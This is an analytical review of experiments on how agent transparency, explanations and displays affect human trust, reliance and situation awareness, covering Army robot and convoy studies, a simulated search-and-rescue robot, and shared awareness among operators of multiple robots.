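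The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that the soldiers in the squad always responded correctly to events along the course, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening and did the wrong thing. The base-defence experiments left out this kind of failure, in which an agent misreads the scene and then explains an action based on the misreading.

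The robot's reliability affected people's trust in it and their opinion of it, but its transparency mostly did not. After seeing an error, participants expected the robot to be less reliable in future, even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings of its future reliability recovered slowly, but they stayed less confident in their own judgement of the robot for the rest of the trials. They also rated the unreliable robot as less likable, intelligent, safe and lifelike. Neither reliability nor transparency affected how many targets participants detected, how heavy they found the workload, or their situation awareness scores.

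The lasting effect of an error on trust can be reasonable. Suppose a robot handles four events correctly and gets the fifth wrong, which puts its record at 80%. If it makes no mistakes in the next 15 events, its record rises to 95%, but it can never return to 100%. A person who kept count would lower their rating sharply after the error and then raise it slowly, much as the participants did. Determining whether they overreacted would require comparing their estimates with how often the robot was right. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that trust responds to errors, which is necessary for calibration, but not that people ended up trusting the robot the right amount.

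Wright and colleagues describe a within-subject design, in which each participant experiences all the conditions, but the Army Research Laboratory contrasts participants who saw an error with others who never did. These descriptions are difficult to reconcile, which makes the size of the effect harder to judge. The direction of the result is the same in both.

The comparison between reliability and transparency also depends on how much the researchers varied each. Even the less transparent robot always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the outcomes it expected. The more transparent one added the underlying logic of its decisions. The difference in reliability was easy to notice, because the robot made mistakes beside soldiers who were getting it right. Wright and colleagues conclude cautiously that reliability "may be a stronger influence" on how people see the robot. The experiment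 supports this for an extra layer of explanation, but it does not show that people would trust a robot that explained nothing as much as one that explained itself.

The Army Research Laboratory reports that transparency did increase trust, but only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. This wording closely matches one part of a four-part questionnaire that the same research group used in earlier work, so the finding probably concerns one set of ratings and not a particular stage of the mission. If so, it deserves some caution, because four independent tests at the 5% significance level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Wright, the lead researcher, suggests that detailed explanations might reduce some effects of unreliability for specific tasks. This would be desirable only if the explanations restored trust that people had wrongly withdrawn,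 since reducing a justified loss of trust would make calibration worse.

### Whether awareness explains the changes in trust

According to the argument for transparency, a better display improves awareness, which then changes trust. A rise in both scores would not be enough to show this, because a display could affect each separately. For instance, the predicted outcomes on the squad robot's screen could help people answer the awareness questions and also make the robot look competent. Trust might then have risen just as much among people who learned nothing from the predictions.

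In the pilot, students scored the same on the common awareness questions whether they saw status icons alone or zones as well, but trust fell slightly with icons alone and rose when zones were added. The zones also helped students understand why the robot was losing resources, which the common questions didn't test. This may not explain the rise in trust, because students who also saw the forecasts understood the reason almost as well and their trust did not rise. The groups were too small to support firm conclusions about either pattern.

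The four-display experiment provides the strongest evidence of a link between trust and awareness. The display with predictions improved both trust and people's ability to foresee the robot's future state over the same two simpler displays. It also did better on understanding the robot's reasoning, but those results matched trust less closely, because the display earned more trust than the basic one without reliably improving understanding. The experiment was the only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review that measured awareness.

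In the experiment with robot errors, trust changed while awareness scores did not. People must have noticed the errors to react to them, which suggests that the awareness scores missed something that mattered for trust. Perhaps the scores reflected how well people followed the robot's current state and plans, while trust depended on how often it made mistakes.

Transparency had no effect on awareness in that experiment, but this does not contradict Selkowitz and colleagues. In their work, the gains came from adding predicted outcomes to reasons. The robot in the later experiment gave both in every condition, so participants always had the information most likely to help.

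Studies in which people only watch a robot may also be a poor place to look for the benefits of transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments and distinguishes between responding to an agent's proposals, supervising agents, and only monitoring them. It concludes that transparency shows promise for awareness and performance in the first two roles, but does not extend that conclusion to monitoring. People who have to act on what they see have more reason to study an explanation, and researchers can check their trust ratings against their decisions.

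The four-display experiment could have supported a more direct test, because each person used every display. If awareness explains the rise in trust, trust should have risen most in the people whose understanding improved most when the predictions appeared, and changed little in those who learned nothing. Even a clear result could have another cause, such as some people paying closer attention to the screen. A stronger experiment would keep the display the same and change how much people learn from it, for example by training only half of them to read the predictions. It would also vary how often the robot errs, since better awareness should raise trust in a reliable robot and lower it in an unreliable one.

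## Routing a convoy: more reasoning, no clear gain in trust

Unlike the squad robot's observers, people in a convoy task run by members of the same Army group received advice, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers measured reliance, trust and awareness together. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked whether operators who can see an agent's reasons are less likely to accept bad advice. They published a fuller account, with a second experiment, in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017).

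Accepting advice without checking it is a form of complacency. Researchers call it automation bias when it leads to a wrong decision. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives the example of US Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq War, who mistakenly fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The crews had followed the system's automated threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

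### The task and the three displays

Sixty people aged 18 to 32, recruited through a large university in the southern United States, each supervised a convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. The convoy followed a planned route through a simulated town. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, and whenever the convoy neared one, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour. The operator either accepted the detour or kept to the original route. Command sent messages reporting whether the hazard was real or had cleared.

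Each operator completed three half-hour missions and received six recommendations in each, four right and two wrong. Between decisions, operators answered questions from command, ignored messages meant for other units, and clicked on armed civilians in the camera feeds. The vehicles stopped once the operator acknowledged a recommendation, so operators did not have to rush their route decisions.

The researchers assigned 20 people at random to each of three displays:

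- **No reason:** "Change to convoy path recommended."
- **Reason:** the same message, plus the hazard, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog."
- **Reason and report time:** the same again, plus how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

The reason contained no new facts about the route. Every group could see the hazard on the map and had enough information to choose correctly without RoboLeader. But the reason tied the recommendation to one hazard, which the operator could check against command's messages.

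### Fewer bad recommendations accepted, until the report time appeared

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and report time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Correct-rejection rate (calculated) | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Correct-use rate (calculated) | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

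Operators accepted more than half of the bad recommendations when given no reason for them, but fewer than one in five when given a reason, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). They still accepted about nine in ten of the good recommendations when given a reason, so the reason helped them tell good advice from bad rather than simply making them wary.

Adding the report time undid about 70% of this gain. Operators who saw both the reason and the report time accepted significantly more bad recommendations than those who saw only the reason. They did not accept significantly fewer than those who saw no reason.

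The evidence is weaker for all 18 decisions together. The advantage of giving a reason narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the drop of one correct decision when the report time appeared could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The evidence that too much information does harm therefore comes from the six bad recommendations.

### The best decisions came with the lowest trust

Wright and colleagues expected trust to be highest in the group given the reason alone. Instead, that group, which accepted the fewest bad recommendations, gave the lowest trust ratings after the last mission. The differences between the three groups were not significant overall (p = 0.089), but the scores followed a slight curve (p = 0.046).

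If the curve is real, it counts against the claim that transparency earns trust, because the display that produced the best decisions also produced the least reported trust. That would make sense, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and someone who catches five of its six errors has more reason to doubt it than someone who catches three and takes the rest for good advice. On this reading, the other two groups trusted RoboLeader more partly because they had missed some of its mistakes. But in the base-defence experiment, the display that led to the best decisions also led to more trust than the bare plans did. A change in trust, in either direction, is therefore a poor guide to whether a display has helped.

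Bhaskara cites the convoy work as evidence that trust tends to rise with transparency up to a point. The ratings don't fit this pattern, since trust was lowest at the middle level of transparency and highest at the top level.

There are good reasons to doubt the curve itself:

- It only just met the 5% standard, and it ran in the opposite direction to the prediction.
- The one significant difference between two groups was between the reason alone and the reason with a report time (p = 0.029). A strict correction for the three planned comparisons would require p to be below about 0.017.
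- The researchers did not measure trust in RoboLeader before the missions, so the groups may have differed from the start.
- The curve did not reappear in the second experiment.

It is safest to conclude that giving reasons did not raise trust here, and that the evidence that it lowered trust is weak.

Usability ratings dipped more clearly. On a scale from 8 to 56, operators gave the display with the reason alone 40.8, compared with 46.8 for no reason and 45.8 for the reason with a report time (p = 0.009 overall). However, two of the eight statements they rated were about whether they had used RoboLeader's recommendations and relied heavily on it. Operators who had rightly rejected bad advice might score lower on these, whatever they thought of the display.

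### Complacent or confused?

Wright and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the report time. Operators knew what the number meant, but nobody had told them how to use it. A four-hour-old report of fog might seem recent enough to act on, or old enough for the fog to have lifted. The researchers argue that unsure operators deferred to RoboLeader, and that too much information had made them complacent. Unlike these operators, the invented ambulance driver knew how to use the age of the traffic reports, so she made better decisions once she could see it.

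The evidence that these operators stopped checking is weak. The researchers had proposed short decision times as a sign of complacency, since someone who accepts advice without thinking should be quick. But operators who saw the report time took about 8 seconds to accept bad advice, compared with about 6 for those who saw only the reason. They also took about as long to accept bad advice as to reject it.

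*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), a later paper by the same team, offers a different reading based on eye movements as well as responses. It concludes that operators without reasons were probably complacent, but that those with the most information were more likely overwhelmed and struggled to put it all together. An earlier paper, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), links greater effort to more complacent behaviour. But the ratings in the 2017 paper do not show that the report time made the task harder. Neither overall workload nor effort differed significantly between the groups, and average effort was highest among operators given no reasons.

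The spread of individual results also suggests confusion. Twelve of the 60 operators got all 18 decisions right, and six of those twelve were in the group that saw the report time. Two others in that group accepted every bad recommendation. Results would vary this way if operators had to invent their own rules for using the report time and some chose better rules than others. If so, a minute of instruction might have removed most of the harm, whereas a complacent operator would need some reason to keep checking.

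Bhaskara describes a related experiment in which people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Participants used more fuel when the display gave both reasons and predictions than when it gave only reasons, though battery use did not differ. Because they chose from three routes rather than accepting or rejecting a recommendation, overload seems a likelier explanation than deference.

### Higher awareness alongside worse decisions

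Bhaskara counted only one study in her review as having measured awareness, but the full convoy report shows that these researchers measured it too. During the missions, operators received questions presented as requests from command. Some tested perception, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. Others tested comprehension (why the operators were on their current route) or projection (how safe that route would be).

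Operators who saw the report time did best on perception, significantly better than those who saw only the reason. Projection scores rose steadily from the first display to the third (p = 0.041 for the trend), while comprehension did not differ. These results are about as fragile as the curve in trust. If they hold, the group with the highest trust and the best awareness of its surroundings accepted more than twice as many bad recommendations as the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that these operators watched the street more closely at the expense of the route decisions. The perception questions were about trucks and bystanders, so operators could score well without understanding RoboLeader.

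### When operators knew more about both routes

In the first experiment, operators knew only that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. In the second, 60 new participants could see hazards on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons were therefore longer and showed how much weight it gave each hazard, for example high for a possible bomb, medium for a sniper and low for fog. The third display again added report times.

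| | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and report times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-rejection rate (calculated) | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Correct-use rate (calculated) | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

None of these measures differed significantly between the displays. Operators who were not shown reasons now rejected most of the bad recommendations, so there were fewer errors for an explanation to prevent. Operators who saw report times accepted bad recommendations most often, but this could be chance. They also spotted fewer armed civilians than those who saw reasons alone (40 compared with 48, p = 0.052), which may mean that the longest messages took attention away from the cameras.

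Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. The table only partly supports this. Operators accepted fewer bad recommendations than in the first experiment, but they also rejected about three in ten of the good ones, up from fewer than one in ten. They made no more correct decisions overall, and significantly fewer with reasons alone.

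The likely cause, according to the researchers, is that operators saw one piece of information about the original route and two about the detour, which gave them more reasons to reject the detour. They caught more of RoboLeader's errors partly because they rejected more of its suggestions, right or wrong, so the two experiments are not a fair test of how much an operator should know.

Differences between operators seemed to matter more this time. Operators with better working memory accepted fewer bad recommendations, although working memory explained only about 8% of the variation. Operators with a better sense of direction made more correct decisions overall, as did those who scored low on a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency around automation.

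Reasons may also help people with low complacency scores more than people with high scores. Without reasons, the two groups rejected bad advice about equally often, but with reasons the low scorers did better. However, the effect of the displays did not differ significantly between the groups, and only five of the 20 people who saw reasons alone were low scorers. The questionnaire is also a doubtful measure of excessive trust in machines. High scorers trusted RoboLeader less than others did and rejected more of its good advice, and in the first experiment the scores had made no significant difference to correct rejections, trust or awareness.

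## Search and rescue with a robot: live displays compared with explanations

In the convoy experiments, RoboLeader explained its reasons in text messages without being asked. Operators can also learn about an agent by watching a live display or by asking it questions. *Impact of Transparency and Explanations on Trust and Situation Awareness* (Ezenyilimba, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Arizona State University that tested these two methods, separately and together, in a simulated search of a collapsed building.

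The researchers use "transparency" only for the live display. In an earlier paper about the same simulation, *A Remote Synthetic Testbed For Human-Robot Teaming*, Wong, Ezenyilimba and colleagues (2021) distinguish transparency from explanation because only transparency is an exchange of information in real time. In the broader sense of the word, live displays and explanations both count as transparency.

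### A robot played by a hidden experimenter

Participants joined over Zoom and watched what seemed to be live video from a robot searching a building room by room in the video game Minecraft. They reported victims, who were coloured red, blue or yellow, and changes to the building, such as fires, collapses and new openings. In the scenario, rescuers would use the resulting map.

The researchers had actually recorded the video in advance, and an experimenter typed the robot's side of a text chat from a script. Experimenters also played an incident commander, who took down the participant's reports. At set points they paused the video so that the robot seemed to have stopped. The participant then had a minute to tell the commander what was wrong and could guess as many times as they liked. If they ran out of time, the commander gave advice anyway and the search went on.

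The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four versions of the robot:

| Version | What the participant could see | What the robot would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed map of the planned route | Only questions about location, such as "What room are we in?" |
| Display only | A map tracking the robot, plus status icons | Only questions about location |
| Explanation only | A fixed map of the planned route | Any question about the mission, such as "Why are you stopped?" |
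| Both | A map tracking the robot, plus status icons | Any question about the mission |

The status icons showed the robot's condition, including its battery and temperature, and hazards around it, such as fire or leaking gas. The robot explained itself only when asked. In the versions without explanations, it ignored any question that was not about location.

Everyone completed an easier mission and then a harder one. The first lasted 14 minutes, with 16 victims, two changes to the building and two stoppages. The second lasted 21 minutes, with 24 victims, eight changes to the building and six stoppages. The causes of those six stoppages included overheating, a low battery and a lost camera signal.

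### Scoring awareness by task performance

The researchers scored situation awareness from what participants reported during the mission. Participants earned 2 points for correctly identifying a victim, 5 for reporting a change to the building, 3 for noticing a stoppage and another 2 for naming its cause. They lost points for mistakes. The researchers then divided each person's points by the maximum possible, which was 52 in the first mission and 118 in the second.

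Ezenyilimba and colleagues say that they equated awareness with team performance, so their experiment can't show whether better awareness leads to better performance. Someone who saw a fire but was too busy to report it would lose points for awareness. SAGAT instead measures awareness by pausing the simulation and asking questions.

The score favours people with more information, as do SAGAT questions that can be answered from only one display. A participant could learn about fires, collapses and the causes of most stoppages by looking at the icons or asking the robot. Building changes and stoppages made up 20 of the 52 points in the first mission and 70 of the 118 in the second. A higher score may therefore mean only that people read an icon and passed the message on. The researchers say that others should validate the scoring system before adopting it widely.

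### Awareness improved, but trust in the robot did not

The researchers calculated that they needed 48 participants and recruited more in case of problems. Their statistical tests imply a final sample of 61, or about 15 people per version.

| Measure | Difference between the four versions | Significant differences between pairs | Second mission compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Significant (p = 0.002) | Baseline lower than each of the others | Lower |
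| Trust in the robot | Not significant (p = 0.117) | None | Lower |
| Trust in the team | Significant (p = 0.025) | Baseline lower than each of the others | Lower |
| Workload | Significant (p = 0.020) | Baseline higher than display only and both | Higher |

All the changes between missions were significant. The differences between versions did not depend reliably on the mission for any of the four measures.

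The live display and the explanations each improved awareness over the baseline, but having both was not significantly better than having either one. This is most likely because either one could replace the other. A participant could learn that the robot was overheating from the temperature icon or by asking why it had stopped, and gained little from learning it twice. However, with about 15 people per version, the experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so having both could still have a modest benefit.

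Ezenyilimba and colleagues go further and credit explanations in particular. They write that the display had little or no impact when participants already had explanations, and that awareness was not as high with the display alone. However, the three richer versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the results would equally support the claim that explanations added little to the display. The experiment shows that people need some way to find out what is wrong with a robot, but it does not show whether a live display or explanations work better.

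The paper also concludes that workload was higher with full explanations, but its tests don't support this. People with both the display and explanations reported significantly less workload than those in the baseline condition, and people with explanations alone did not differ significantly from those in any other condition. Reading the answers took effort, but so did working out the cause of a stoppage without help.

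The researchers had predicted that more explanation would raise trust in the robot, but it did not do so reliably. This may be the right result, because the robot broke down equally often in all four versions, and the questionnaire asked what percentage of the time the robot had functioned successfully, made errors or malfunctioned. People with well-calibrated trust would have given similar ratings whichever version they used.

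The sharp fall in trust between missions also makes sense, since stoppages went from one every seven minutes to one every three and a half. Ezenyilimba and colleagues take the fall as support for their prediction that higher workload reduces trust. But the harder mission also had more breakdowns and always came second, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of workload, breakdowns and order on trust.

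Trust in the team did vary between versions. The team trust questionnaire asked whether teammates could rely on each other and whether some held back relevant information. Participants in the baseline had good reason to think their robot was holding back information, because it ignored most of their questions and they had no icons to consult instead.

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), which also used a simulated search and rescue, found somewhat stronger support for explanations. It compared silent, transparent, explainable and adaptive robots in two tasks, one where person and robot depended heavily on each other and one where they did so less. Communication generally increased people's trust in the robot and their understanding of it, with no evidence of higher workload. In the highly interdependent task, only the explainable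 robot produced better awareness than the silent one.

This doesn't establish that explaining was better than transparency alone, because that would require a significant difference between the robot that explained and the one that was only transparent. Explanations also made people rely on the robot more, which helps only when the robot is right. Greater interdependence between the person and robot raised awareness and workload but lowered trust, reliance and team performance. Because awareness and trust moved in opposite directions here, a designer could not have used one to estimate the other.

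### Awareness now and understanding later

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes a similar distinction between displays and explanations. Display transparency lets people understand in real time what an AI system is doing, which is part of situation awareness. Explainability gives them information, usually afterwards, about the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. Its main benefit is a better mental model, which is their general idea of how the system works.

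Suppose a rescue robot stops in a corridor. Its temperature icon reads 100 and its fire icon is lit, so the operator sends it another way. That evening she learns from an explanation that the robot always takes the shortest route and accounts for heat only once its own temperature rises. On the next search she steers it away from smoke early. The display helped her deal with the first fire, and the explanation later improved her awareness by helping her predict what the robot would do.

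The National Academies committee expects people in fast-moving military work to make decisions mainly from displays, because they have no time to absorb a long explanation. This is the committee's opinion rather than an experimental result. The committee adds that explanations can affect a decision directly when people have time to consider them. For example, the operators defending the simulated base had about two minutes to compare the agent's reasons with their own information.

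The Arizona State experiment only partly fits this division. Its explanations helped during the mission, often within a one-minute stoppage, because many of them were status reports. An icon can answer questions such as "Are you stuck?" and "Is that a fire?" just as well. The robot's answers rarely needed to describe how it made decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the longer-term benefit that the committee has in mind. To test that benefit, researchers could give people explanations in one mission, remove them in the next, and see whether those people still predicted the robot's actions better than people who had never received explanations.

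Unlike displays, explanations on request also depend on people realising they need one. In earlier pilot studies, the Arizona State team found that participants started fewer conversations with the robot than expected. The stoppages gave participants an obvious reason to ask, and a ticking sound made the problem hard to miss. A robot that keeps moving while searching the wrong floor gives its operator no such prompt, though a moving map might reveal the mistake if she looks at it.

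The committee also warns that even explanations with no meaningful new information can lead people to rely too heavily on a system. For instance, people may trust a system more because it uses the right professional vocabulary, without following its reasoning. Fuller explanations are not necessarily safer, because they take longer to read and may describe the reasoning in terms the reader can't use.

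### Miller's objection: telling everything defeats the purpose of delegating

Christopher Miller, who studies how people supervise automation, has a more basic objection to providing all this information during a task. People usually delegate work to a machine to do more with the same time and attention. Following what the machine is doing, and why, takes up some of that attention. If a supervisor had to follow everything, she would save little or nothing by delegating. The burden is greatest when she is busiest, which is also when she most needs the machine's help. Communication is sometimes impossible, for example when an enemy is jamming the radio or a spacecraft is too far away.

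Several experiments seem to contradict this, since workload ratings did not rise with more information. Miller replies that researchers have rarely tested people who were overloaded or short of time, and have often relied on coarse self-ratings such as the NASA Task Load Index. The base-defence operators, for example, made one decision at a time. The Arizona State result also rests on self-ratings, but it is harder for him to dismiss because workload fell when people had a live display. In that experiment, however, the participant had to diagnose the robot's faults. Information saves effort when it replaces work that the person would otherwise do. It adds effort when the machine could have managed without her, and Miller's objection applies mainly to that case.

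His solution is to provide much of the information at another time. Suppose a supervisor and a drone agree before a flight that it will spend an hour travelling to an area and an hour searching it. If the drone finds a target, it will watch the target for another hour, and otherwise it will leave. Forty-five minutes into the flight, the supervisor knows without any message from the drone that it is still travelling, that it is doing so to reach the search area, and that it will start searching in 15 minutes. These three facts correspond to the three SAT levels. If the drone later reports only that it is "monitoring", she can infer that it has found a target.

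The obvious danger is that the plan goes wrong without the supervisor knowing. Miller accepts this and suggests that the drone should at least report departures from the plan. Agreeing on the plan in advance still makes the report shorter, because it only has to cover what has changed.

### Information before, during and after a mission

Barber and colleagues turn this idea into a plan for the Air Force's counter-drone system. Operators would first be trained, then repeat a cycle of briefing, mission and debriefing. Training would cover the system's purpose and design. Each briefing would explain how the system approaches the coming task and how local conditions affect it. The screen could then show less during the mission. In the debriefing, the operator could review puzzling decisions and correct any misunderstanding.

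Under certain conditions, their system has the authority to act against a drone without requesting approval. Operators who don't know those conditions may be confused when it does so, and may trust it less. Explaining the rule on screen while a hostile drone approaches would be bad timing, but a briefing before the shift might solve the problem.

A briefing cannot replace a live display, however. From a briefing, the operator can learn what the system is for, how it chooses actions and what it plans to do, but not that an interceptor broke down two minutes ago. A briefing can also go out of date. According to the National Academies committee, some researchers expect systems that keep learning to make real-time displays more important, because operators will be less and less able to rely on past experience to understand them. Others, including Miller, expect operators in demanding military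 work to be too busy to use such displays, so the information must come before or after the operation. The committee concluded that the best timing for different kinds of operation "needs to be determined".

The best evidence for debriefing comes from human teams. Miller cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, in which debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% over control groups. This makes debriefing plausible for people working with machines, but does not test it in that setting. Human colleagues can ask each other what they were thinking and change how they work together, while a machine may give a neat explanation that does not match how it reached its decision. Miller also points out that discussion can lead a team into groupthink or normalize bad habits.

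In 2022 Barber and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested transparency during tasks but had not evaluated its effects in the other phases. They proposed an experiment with six groups but reported no results. One group would receive the extra information in all four phases, one would receive it in none, and each of the other four would go without it in one phase. They would repeat the cycle of briefing, mission and debriefing, and measure trust, reliance and common ground (the understanding that operator and system share).

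Comparing the first two groups would show whether the whole package helped. The other four groups would be less informative if the phases can replace one another, as the display and explanations seemed to in the collapsed building. For example, if either the briefing or the debriefing could teach operators when the system acts alone, removing only one would do little harm. Both would then look unnecessary, although removing both might do great harm. Groups that received the information in only one phase would help show whether the phases can replace one another.

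A further difficulty, which Barber and colleagues acknowledge, is that operators cannot run a mission without some information about the task. They suggest varying mainly what people learn about the system's underlying principles, because that information is easier to add or remove. The results would then apply more to explanations of how a system works than to live information about what it is doing.

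### Separating what a robot does, why, and what comes next

The Arizona State researchers separated two ways of delivering information, but each could carry several kinds of content. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) separated the kinds of content by varying how clearly a robot's behaviour showed what it was doing (legibility), why it was doing it (explainability) and what it would do next (predictability). These roughly match SAT levels 1, 2 and 3.

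In their first experiment, 322 people recruited online each saw one of eight illustrated scenes of a robot heading to a charging station. The scenes covered every combination of high and low levels of the three qualities. Participants then rated their performance trust, which is confidence that the robot is competent and reliable, and their moral trust, which is confidence that it is honest and well-meaning.

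| What the researchers varied | Effect on performance trust | Effect on moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Significant | Significant |
| Legibility | Significant | Significant |
| Predictability | Significant | Not significant |

All the significant effects were increases, and none of the three qualities significantly changed the effect of another. Predictability plausibly matters less for moral trust, because being able to predict what a swindler will do doesn't improve anyone's opinion of him, while an agent that shows its actions and explains its reasons may seem to be hiding less. But a significant effect on one kind of trust and a non-significant effect on the other don't prove that the two effects differ in size.

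The result also differs from that for the squad robot, which people trusted more than its basic version when it gave both reasons and predictions, but not when it gave reasons alone. Those people watched the robot pass through a series of obstacles and could compare its predictions with what happened. The people judging the charging robot saw only one scene, so they had little besides the quality of its explanation to judge it by.

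Participants also did not fully separate the three qualities. Explainability had a larger effect on how predictable the robot seemed (about 12% of the variation, leaving aside the other factors) than predictability did (about 7%). A reason such as "my battery is low" also tells people where the robot is going. The researchers varied the three qualities separately, but participants could infer one from another, so the separate effects on trust should be interpreted with caution.

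In a second experiment, 901 people, taking part in English, German or Italian, watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each saw a version with either high or low transparency. High transparency raised performance trust by 0.73 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.38. Because all three qualities changed together, the result supports the general effect on both kinds of trust but not the finding about predictability.

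Differences between language groups were sometimes larger than those due to transparency. Italian participants' moral trust was more than one standard deviation above that of either other group, about three times the effect of transparency. Culture or the translated questionnaire could explain this. The effects of transparency may also be larger than usual, because Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the charging scene after a pretest showed that it brought out differences in transparency well.

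In these experiments, transparency made people trust the robot more after a single picture or short video, before they had much evidence that it deserved their trust. They did not work with the robot or decide whether to follow its advice, and the researchers did not vary how often it was right.

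## Sharing information among several teammates

Every experiment described so far had one participant working with, or watching, the machines. They can show whether a person understands an agent, but not whether two people who work with the same agents understand the situation in the same way. In a warehouse or a command post, several people may give orders to the same robots, and each needs to know what the others are about to do.

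### Two operators and nine robots

Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had pairs of operators control nine small robots. The 18 participants were university students who had never used the system. Each used an iPad that overlaid virtual copies of the robots and objects on its camera view of the real ones. Operators sent the robots commands by dragging the virtual copies. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area and could score up to 8 points.

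If both operators moved the same robot or object, the system followed whichever command came last, so operators who did not know each other's plans could undo each other's work.

Every pair played four games, one with each version of the screen, in random order:

- **No feedback:** operators could send commands but received no information about the robots' status or their partner's actions.
- **Central:** each robot had a label with its current task and an arrow for its heading. The partner's commands also appeared, but only on robots and objects that the operator's camera was pointing at.
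- **Peripheral:** icons at the edges of the screen showed which robots were moving or faulty and which objects were in use, and a log listed the partner's last three commands. An operator could also "lock" an object, which marked it in red on the partner's screen as one they intended to move.
- **Mixed:** the central and peripheral information together.

After each game, the students rated how well they had understood their partner and the robots, and how far they trusted the interface.

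| Rating | Order of the displays, highest first | p |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the partner's intentions | Mixed, peripheral, central, no feedback | below 0.001 |
| Understanding the partner's actions | Mixed, then peripheral and central (tied), no feedback | below 0.001 |
| Following the progress of the game | Mixed, central, peripheral, no feedback | below 0.001 |
| Understanding what the robots were doing | Central, peripheral, mixed, no feedback | 0.003 |
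| Overall trust | Peripheral, mixed, then central and no feedback (tied) | 0.005 |

The mixed display ranked first for understanding the partner but only third for understanding the robots, even though it included all the robot information from the other two. Perhaps the extra material at the edges distracted people from the labels on the robots. The central display ranked first for understanding the robots but was not the most trusted, and people trusted it no more than the screen with no feedback.

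The peripheral display's advantage in trust was also inconsistent across measures. It scored highest on a rating of accuracy (p = 0.007), but the displays did not differ significantly on competence, reliability or faith, and differed only marginally on predictability (p = 0.095).

These rankings are less certain than they look. Each p-value comes from a test of whether the four displays differed at all, and Patel and colleagues report no tests between pairs of displays. The screen with no feedback came last, or tied for last, on every rating in the table, so much of the evidence may show only that some feedback is better than none. They also ran 27 such tests, and a strict correction for that many would require p to be below about 0.002. The three ratings about the partner and the game would meet that threshold, but overall trust would not. The 18 students also made up only nine teams, and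 both members of each team rated the same game.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the mixed display was the best overall. They gave each display points for its place in each ranking and added them up. The mixed display scored 43.5, the central display 40 and the peripheral display 39. This method counts a small difference in frustration as heavily as a large one in understanding a partner, so a lead of 3.5 points doesn't mean much. The students' preferences are more convincing. The mixed display got the maximum possible score, so all 18 students ranked it first. But the researchers also treat a vote of ten to eight for the central display over the peripheral one as confirming a prediction, though a split that uneven would often occur by chance.

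Points scored, the only objective measure, did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.135). Teams improved with practice from game to game, which may have hidden a real difference. The researchers call the study exploratory in some ways because of its small sample.

### Measuring shared awareness directly

The students rated how well they understood their partner, but nobody checked whether they were right. Two operators could both give themselves the highest rating even if each wrongly expected the other to fetch the last box.

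Teammates have shared awareness when they have the same picture of what they all need to know. To measure this directly, an experimenter would pause the game, as in SAGAT, ask both operators the same questions, and compare their answers with the truth and with each other. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) presents a measure of this kind developed for a military exercise. The invented answers below show how it might work for two operators, Ana and Ben, in a game like the one with nine robots.

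| Question | Truth | Ana | Ben | Agree? | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which robot has a fault? | Robot 4 | Robot 4 | Robot 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Which box will Ana move next? | Blue | Blue | Blue | Yes | Yes |
| How many points does the team have? | 3 | 3 | 4 | No | No |
| Which box is Ben moving? | Green | Red | Green | No | No |
| Where will robot 7 stop? | By the door | At the goal | By the wall | No | No |
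| Is the path to the goal clear? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana and Ben each get three of the six questions right, and they give the same answer to three, so their individual accuracy and their agreement are both 50%. They are both right on only two questions, so their accurate shared awareness is 33%.

Individual scores can't replace this comparison. If Ana and Ben had each been right on three of the six questions, their average score would have been 50%, but their accurate shared awareness would have been 50% if they were right on the same three and zero if they were right on a different three.

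Agreement alone is no better as a measure. Suppose a new display wrongly shows that robot 7 will stop at the goal, and both operators believe it. They now agree on four questions instead of three, but both are still right on only two. An experimenter who measured only agreement would conclude that the display had helped.

Some agreement is also due to chance. Two people who guess the answer to a yes-or-no question will agree half the time, so questions with many possible answers are better for this purpose.

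Researchers differ on how to classify the last row of the table, where both operators are wrong in the same way. Saner and colleagues started from a scheme that counts this as shared but inaccurate awareness, but decided not to count it as shared awareness. That is sensible for a single score, but it groups shared mistakes with open disagreements, even though Endsley and Jones consider open disagreements less dangerous. Reporting agreement and accuracy separately would be safer.

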